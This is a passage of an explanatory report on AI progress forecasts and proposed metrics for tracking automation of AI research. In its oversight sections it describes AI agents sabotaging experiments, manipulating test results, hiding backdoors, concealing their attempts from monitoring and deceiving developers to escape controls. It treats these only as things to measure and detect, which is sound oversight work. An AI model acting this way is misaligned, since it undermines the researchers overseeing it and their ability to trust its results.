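| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours 6 minutes. That result already met the public's forecast for the end of the year and nearly met the other two forecasts.

The experts' median forecast of 3.4 hours for the end of 2026 implies that the record doubles about every seven months, as it did on average from 2019 to 2025. If it doubled every four months, as more recent estimates suggest, it would reach about 6.4 hours by then. The 2026 forecast is also hard to reconcile with the experts' median of 8 hours for 2030, which would mean the record doubled only about once every two and a half to three years after 2026. Perhaps the experts expected a sharp slowdown, but they may not have compared their answers.

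For its forecasts, the panel defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as a commercial system that beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost. The median expert sees an 80% chance that most panelists will agree before 2100 that such a system exists and, if so, expects it in 2050. Because the 2050 date sets aside the 20% chance that they won't agree by then, someone who held exactly these views would consider AGI more likely than not only by the late 2050s.

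### From coding uplift to a date

The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, used to base its forecasts mainly on time horizons, but nobody knew what horizon would correspond to fully automated coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) give most weight to coding uplift instead. They forecast when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning when a leading company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

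Their simple version assumes that uplift minus one, the extra output due to AI, grows exponentially:

months until Automated Coder = doubling time × log₂((uplift needed − 1) / (uplift now − 1))

Daniel Kokotajlo estimates a current uplift of 2, a doubling time of 5 months and a required uplift of 20. The extra output (uplift minus 1) must grow from 1 to 19, which takes 4.25 doublings, or 21 months from August 2026. The table shows the effect of changing one of his estimates at a time.

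| Estimates | Months | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo's | 21 | May 2028 |
| Uplift is only 1.2 now | 33 | May 2029 |
| Extra output doubles every 3.5 months | 15 | November 2027 |
| An uplift of 32 is needed | 25 | September 2028 |

The doubling time matters a great deal but has weak support. It comes partly from Anthropic's staff surveys, in which reported uplift rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months. Lifland and colleagues argue that overestimation by staff doesn't affect the doubling time much unless it has been getting worse. That holds if staff exaggerate the extra output by a constant factor. But if they exaggerate total output, as the developers in METR's first trial did, a small error in the early figure greatly changes the estimated growth. If staff overstated total output by 20% throughout, the early uplift was 1.04 rather than 1.25, and the extra output grew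 56-fold rather than 12-fold.

In the full model, the team also extrapolates revenue and time horizons. Kokotajlo was struck that all three methods gave him similar dates. But he chose the inputs to all three, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* concedes that the team may have been subconsciously biased towards its existing views. The final August medians for the Automated Coder ranged from November 2027 for Kokotajlo to January 2030 for Eli Lifland, assuming nobody deliberately slows development.

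### How reviews word a verdict

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) considers five obstacles to an explosion driven by software alone. Its 22 authors include Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton, and researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft.

| Obstacle | Verdict | What nobody knows yet |
|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | Would not prevent an explosion, on limited data | Whether past returns will hold |
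| Computing power | Mixed evidence | Whether useful experiments must grow along with the largest training runs |
| Data | Depends on the field | How far fast, automatic feedback works outside areas such as maths and code |
| Tasks that resist automation | Need not prevent an explosion if automation is fast enough | Which tasks these are |
| Slow processes | No direct evidence | How far companies can avoid training runs that last months |

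The conclusion about diminishing returns depends on estimates of the return to research. Cunningham and colleagues put it at about 1, while Chan and colleagues cite central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from three areas of AI. If research were fully automated, the return stayed in that range and nothing else limited progress, it would be ten times as fast within about a year and a half. With a return of exactly 1, progress wouldn't accelerate.

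The 22 signatories conclude that there is "a coherent pathway" to an explosion that is consistent with the evidence. They also accept that productivity gains haven't yet reached the necessary level, though newer systems are probably getting close. Because much of the evidence is missing, their conclusion is a modest claim, compatible with a probability of 10% or 60%. They could all sign it without agreeing on a probability, which also means nobody can check later whether it was accurate.

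The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which the UK government's science department published in February, is a much larger review, with more than 90 named contributors. Chan and colleagues cite it on the risk of losing control of advanced AI and to support their statement that using AI systems reliably for oversight remains an unsolved problem. Six of their paper's 22 authors, including Bengio and Hinton, also contributed to the February report, so agreement between the two reviews is weaker evidence than it would be if different people had written them.

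### The forecasters' record

Forecasters have mostly underestimated AI progress. In a late 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert predicted that the best score on a set of hard programming problems would be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed. The institute's post *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* concludes that the median expert is "substantially underestimating" progress. A reader commented on the post that the test had only 15 problems, so GPT-5.2 had solved five. The expert forecast for 2026 was equivalent to about two. However, the institute had found the same tendency on three older benchmarks, where superforecasters underestimated progress even more than the experts did (Forecasting Research Institute, 2025).

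People who follow AI full time have made similar mistakes. METR's Ajeya Cotra made forecasts for 2026 on 14 January, but wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that those for software engineering already seemed much too conservative a month later. In April, Greenblatt raised his probability of fully automated AI research by the end of 2028 from around 15% to a bit below 30%, according to Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks*, though he called these guesses unstable.

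Zvi reports that Greenblatt had also expected AI progress to speed up by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026. METR later put the speedup in Anthropic's benchmark scores at a factor of 1.9, which implies a factor of about 1.7 from AI's contribution. If Greenblatt was forecasting AI's contribution, 1.7 is the fairer comparison, and he predicted less than half of the increase in speed. But if Tadepalli is right that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration, AI's contribution is well below 1.7, and Greenblatt's forecast was much closer.

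The AI Futures Project also underestimated how much AI would speed up progress. Its *AI Futures Model* (2025) pushed the forecast for automated coding back by three to five years, largely because the team had come to expect less speed-up before coding was fully automated. By August 2026 the team had moved its dates earlier again, but even its most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by 1.7 times in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues therefore revised their forecasts sharply in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (2026). All of them now think that AI able to replace a company's whole human research staff will probably arrive in 2027, unless companies or governments slow development down.

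The METR report was the biggest reason for this revision, so the new forecasts don't independently support METR's conclusions. They are also subject to METR's uncertainty about how much of the acceleration AI caused. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance for 2027 below 50%, but not far below, and worries that some people are overreacting.

Some forecasts have been too bold. In March 2025, Anthropic told the US government that it expected systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners in most fields by late 2026 or early 2027. Greenblatt explains his doubts about this in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* The deadline hasn't quite passed, but in October 2026 AI was still speeding up Anthropic's research mainly by assisting people. In August, the AI Futures Project judged progress to be 70% to 90% as fast as *AI 2027* had predicted. Forecasters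 can therefore underestimate test scores and still overestimate what AI will do in real work. Naam complains that the best-known forecasts make the second mistake.

### Insiders and outsiders

Researchers at frontier companies mostly told Field and colleagues that they saw a fairly clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles. One participant with experience inside a company explained that people there had repeatedly seen arguments against fast progress turn out to be false. Insiders can also use models months before outsiders.

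People who already believe in rapid progress are more likely to join AI companies, and the companies have investors to impress. Some participants said academics face pressures too, because scepticism brings respect in universities and talking about an intelligence explosion can make a researcher look like a crackpot.

Asking people what they would give up to keep a tool may reduce some of this bias. OpenAI reports that it asked its researchers, in separate questions, how much of their team's staff or computing power they would give up to keep frontier coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40% of staff and 30% of computing power. If a team with agents and 60% of its staff is as productive as the full team without them, the agents make each person about 1.7 times as productive (1/0.6). Greenblatt's formula gives a factor of about 1.3 for the answer about computing power.

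Both figures are far below the 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported on Slack. These estimates could be too low, since researchers who lost the frontier agents might still have older ones, and a team might give up its least productive members first. The companies and models also differ. Still, the gap is a reason to ask people about trade-offs rather than how many times more productive they feel.

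## Proposals for regular reporting by AI companies

Forecasters, economists and outside reviewers depend on the figures that companies choose to release. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan and colleagues, March 2026) proposes 14 metrics that companies, governments and independent organisations could track regularly.

The metrics cover the extent of automation, the pace of AI progress (including whether safety research keeps up with capabilities research), and oversight, meaning how well people understand and control the research. Chan and colleagues divide oversight into demand, capacity and achievement. Suppose agents write 1,000 code changes a week, of which 300 are risky enough to need careful human review (demand). Staff have time for 250 reviews (capacity) but carry out only 150 (achievement). The "oversight gap" between demand and achievement is then 150. Hiring more reviewers raises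 capacity, but the gap stays the same if managers keep skipping reviews to save time.

Automation can narrow or widen the gap. Agents keep detailed logs and can help check each other's work, but they also produce more work to check, and people who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

### Spending on chips and people

The capital share is the percentage of research and development spending that goes to computing power. If AI takes over work that staff used to do, this share should rise. Companies can calculate it easily because they already track research spending for budgets and taxes.

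Suppose a company spends $3 billion a year on computing power for research and $1 billion on its researchers. Its capital share is 75%. The next year it doubles its spending on computing power while payroll stays flat, so the share rises to 86% (6/7). The company may have spent the extra $3 billion on a larger training run while its researchers worked as before, or on agents that took over the researchers' coding and experiments and left them to supervise.

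The capital share is the same in both cases, but the distribution of computing power, another of the metrics, differs. This metric measures how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, evaluation, serving customers and "internal inference", which means running finished models for the company's own use.

| | Year before | Larger training run | Agents take over work |
|---|---|---|---|
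| Computing power for research | $3 billion | $6 billion | $6 billion |
| Payroll | $1 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Capital share | 75% | 86% | 86% |
| Spending on internal agents | $0.3 billion | $0.3 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Agents' share of research computing | 10% | 5% | 55% |

Chan and colleagues would measure this distribution in computing operations instead of dollars, which would also show whether spending had doubled only because chips became more expensive. Still, a rise to 55% doesn't prove that agents replaced anyone's work, since the agents may be doing extra work.

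A flat capital share can mislead too. People may become more valuable as AI takes over the work around them, at least until AI can do everything. If the company in the example also doubled its researchers' pay, its capital share would stay at 75% even if agents had taken over all the coding.

OpenAI has shared a related figure with AISI, according to Inc. Russia's report on AISI's letter to the British prime minister. At the prices outside customers pay, OpenAI's use of agents in September 2026 would have cost about twice as much as its researchers' pay, excluding stock awards. Using customer prices and excluding stock probably both raise the ratio. For example, if running the agents costs OpenAI half the customer price and stock doubles researchers' pay, the ratio falls from 2 to 0.5.

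Only the company has exact figures for its computing power, though outsiders can roughly estimate it from public spending data. Chan and colleagues consider the distribution of computing power highly sensitive because it would reveal a company's resources and research productivity to competitors. They suggest that governments collect it confidentially, along with the capital share.

### Researchers' time and major decisions

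To find out whether agents have taken over researchers' work, a company could track how researchers spend their time. Software would sort what appears on their screens into categories such as writing code, designing experiments, attending meetings, directing agents and checking agents' output. A shift from doing research to directing and checking AI would be strong evidence of automation. Time spent on coding would fall if agents had taken it over, but not if the company had only paid for a larger training run.

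Time spent checking AI also shows how much oversight people achieve. But a fall in this time could mean either that agents make fewer mistakes or that people have stopped looking for them. Time-tracking software can't record someone solving a problem on a walk, and time use may change because the company has changed its priorities. An outside organisation could build the software, but the company would have to run it and persuade staff to accept monitoring.

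A separate survey would cover AI's role in major decisions, such as whether to start a large training run or release a model. The people responsible would record whether AI proposed the options, supplied the analysis, made a recommendation that they adopted almost unchanged, or raised a concern that changed the outcome. The company could add these questions to its existing approval forms. An increase in AI's role would mean that it was taking over judgements people have so far kept for themselves, which would increase the need for oversight. The survey could also show the influence of an AI that mainly chooses experiments, which a measure based on working hours would almost entirely miss.

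The answers are subjective, however, and researchers may play down AI's role to protect their reputations. More AI involvement in decisions also doesn't speed up progress if the decisions are bad. Chan and colleagues again suggest confidential reporting to governments because the answers could reveal a company's strategy.

### Mistakes and sabotage

To find out whether checking works, a company could randomly sample AI-written code, analyses and logs from monitoring training runs. For each sample, it would record the kind of review, the defects people found, how serious they were, and when they were found. If the defect rate rises while the amount of review stays the same, people probably need to supervise the agents more closely. But the rate may also rise because reviewers are looking harder, and reviewers who are used to human mistakes may miss the ones AI makes. The company would have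 to collect this data itself, although an outside auditor could recheck a sample.

Each company would separately count subversion incidents, in which an AI system tries to undermine real research, for example by sabotaging an experiment, manipulating test results or hiding a backdoor (a secret way in) in the company's software. For each incident, the company would record which model was involved, how independently it was working, how staff detected the attempt, and whether the model seemed to be pursuing a goal or had misunderstood its instructions. A rise in attempts increases the need for oversight, even if the company stops all of them.

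The count is easy to misread because it includes only the attempts a company detects. Suppose agents make 200 attempts in one year and monitoring catches 10%, so the company reports 20 incidents. The next year, agents make 100 attempts and better monitoring catches 50%, so the company reports 50. Reported incidents have more than doubled although the number of attempts has halved. A company could also report fewer incidents because its models have become better at hiding their attempts.

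Another of the 14 metrics can partly correct for this. In a controlled copy of the company's research environment, testers tell a model to attempt sabotage and measure how often the monitoring catches it. Dividing the reported incidents by this detection rate gives the correct totals in the example, 20/0.1 = 200 and 50/0.5 = 100. In practice, the estimate would be rough, because a model told to sabotage an experiment may go about it differently from one that does so unprompted.

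Outside attackers are another reason to record what agents do. Sarma and colleagues point out that research agents have the same access as insiders to a company's most sensitive code, data and models. An attacker who took control of one could subtly influence how future AI systems develop. Chan and colleagues' metrics include a list of what agents may do without human approval, which would help show how much damage such an attacker could cause. But a written rule requiring approval offers little protection if staff approve every request without reviewing it.

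### Where the requests agree

In September 2026 Anthropic published a proposal, *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, together with some of its own figures. The proposal overlaps considerably with Chan and colleagues' metrics and with the reporting gaps that Sarma and colleagues identified for RAND.

| Information | Chan and colleagues | Sarma and colleagues | Anthropic |
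|---|---|---|---|
| How much of the research AI does | Yes, through several metrics | Yes | Yes |
| Use of computing power | Across all activities | For experiments directed by AI | Across broad areas |
| Oversight of agents | Yes | Not among the three gaps | Yes |
| How much progress comes from AI's ideas | Only indirectly | Yes | Not among the three measurements |

All three proposals include AI's share of the research and some measure of computing power. Sarma and colleagues' measure of computing power is narrower but probably harder to record, because a researcher and an agent often direct an experiment together.

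AISI's primer of 30 November also covers the evidence that would help governments and the public track research automation. According to Inc. Russia, AISI's letter promised draft voluntary standards within weeks on monitoring advanced models, transparency about automated research, and risk management. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, the British government calls for developers to be open about what they know, report incidents quickly and let independent experts check how they manage risks. These requests share the general aims of Chan and colleagues' metrics, especially on incidents, but asking for transparency does not settle which figures a company should report.

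### Secrecy, gaming and definitions

Figures on how a company divides its computing power could show competitors where it expects its next advance. They could also help competitors speed up, which was Anthropic's main argument for redacting METR's assessment. Chan and colleagues suggest giving sensitive figures only to auditors or key officials, or publishing averages for the whole industry.

Averages protect companies' secrets less when only a few companies report. Suppose three companies publish an average capital share of 80%. A company whose own share is 75% can work out that its two competitors average 82.5%. With two companies, each could calculate the other's exact figure. An average can also hide a dangerous change at one company. Publishing figures a year late would protect secrets better, but the figures would be much less useful as a warning. Confidential reporting avoids both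 problems, provided the officials can keep the figures secure and understand them.

Companies may also have reasons to distort the figures. Chan and colleagues worry that companies could understate automation to avoid government intervention, and suggest that outside organisations collect some of the data using standard methods. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a more detailed system for reporting the use of computing power. Each company would log every job on its chips, including how long it ran and what it was for, and publish only the totals. This could help governments verify an agreed slowdown, but such an agreement would give companies a strong reason to cheat, for example by labelling capabilities research as safety work.

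Dean and Larsen accept that their basic system isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that stronger auditing could limit the error to about 6%. If that means six percentage points of a company's total computing power, a company that reports using 20% for capabilities research could really be using up to 26%. That is still far below the 66% in their example of a company that hasn't slowed down, but smaller changes would be harder to verify.

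Even honest companies may measure the same thing differently. One might classify the computing power a model uses to attempt tasks during reinforcement learning as training, while another classifies it as internal inference. "Human review" could mean anything from a glance to a detailed audit. Standard tax definitions of research spending could help with the capital share, but most of the other metrics need new definitions. Until companies agree on them, it is safer to compare a company with its own past than with its competitors, as long as its method hasn't changed.

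Chan and colleagues also acknowledge that the metrics, however they are defined, might hardly change even if progress sped up dramatically. This could happen if a highly automated company were held back only by people's choice of research directions, and then handed that choice to AI.

### What companies had to report by December 2026

Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators from several independent organisations and giving them access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. The evaluators are supposed to check Anthropic's safety practices, report incidents and monitor metrics such as the share of research done by AI. OpenAI has also announced that it will allow "at least some form of embedded evaluators", according to thezvi's *AI #197*. Both arrangements are voluntary.

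The same newsletter reports that OpenAI has also released figures for the perplexity of its base models over time and proposed perplexity as a measure of progress. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A perplexity of 8 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options for the next piece of text. A base model has been through pretraining but not the later stages of training, so the measure misses gains from reinforcement learning. It also doesn't show how much AI contributed to an improvement.

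Chan and colleagues note that California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to describe how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight. As enacted in 2025, the law also requires developers to send summaries of any such assessments to the state every three months or on another reasonable schedule. They must report a model that deceives them to escape their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk. Many of the incidents in Chan and colleagues' count, such as an agent sabotaging a small experiment, would probably not meet that threshold. A developer could also comply with all these requirements without revealing its capital share or how much of its research is done by AI.

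The European Union's AI Act requires companies to disclose some information about the computing power they use for training. Companies can show that they comply with the Act by following its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Act's duties for general-purpose models mainly apply once a company puts a model on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that only the company's own researchers use. METR's guide to frontier AI rules also covers New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois' SB 315.

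Britain has so far chosen voluntary standards. In October, the AI Security Institute's *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) ruled out trying to impose requirements on developers, but said good practice could later inform formal technical standards. The British government has promised details of new international standards for discussion before the next G20 meeting in Miami.
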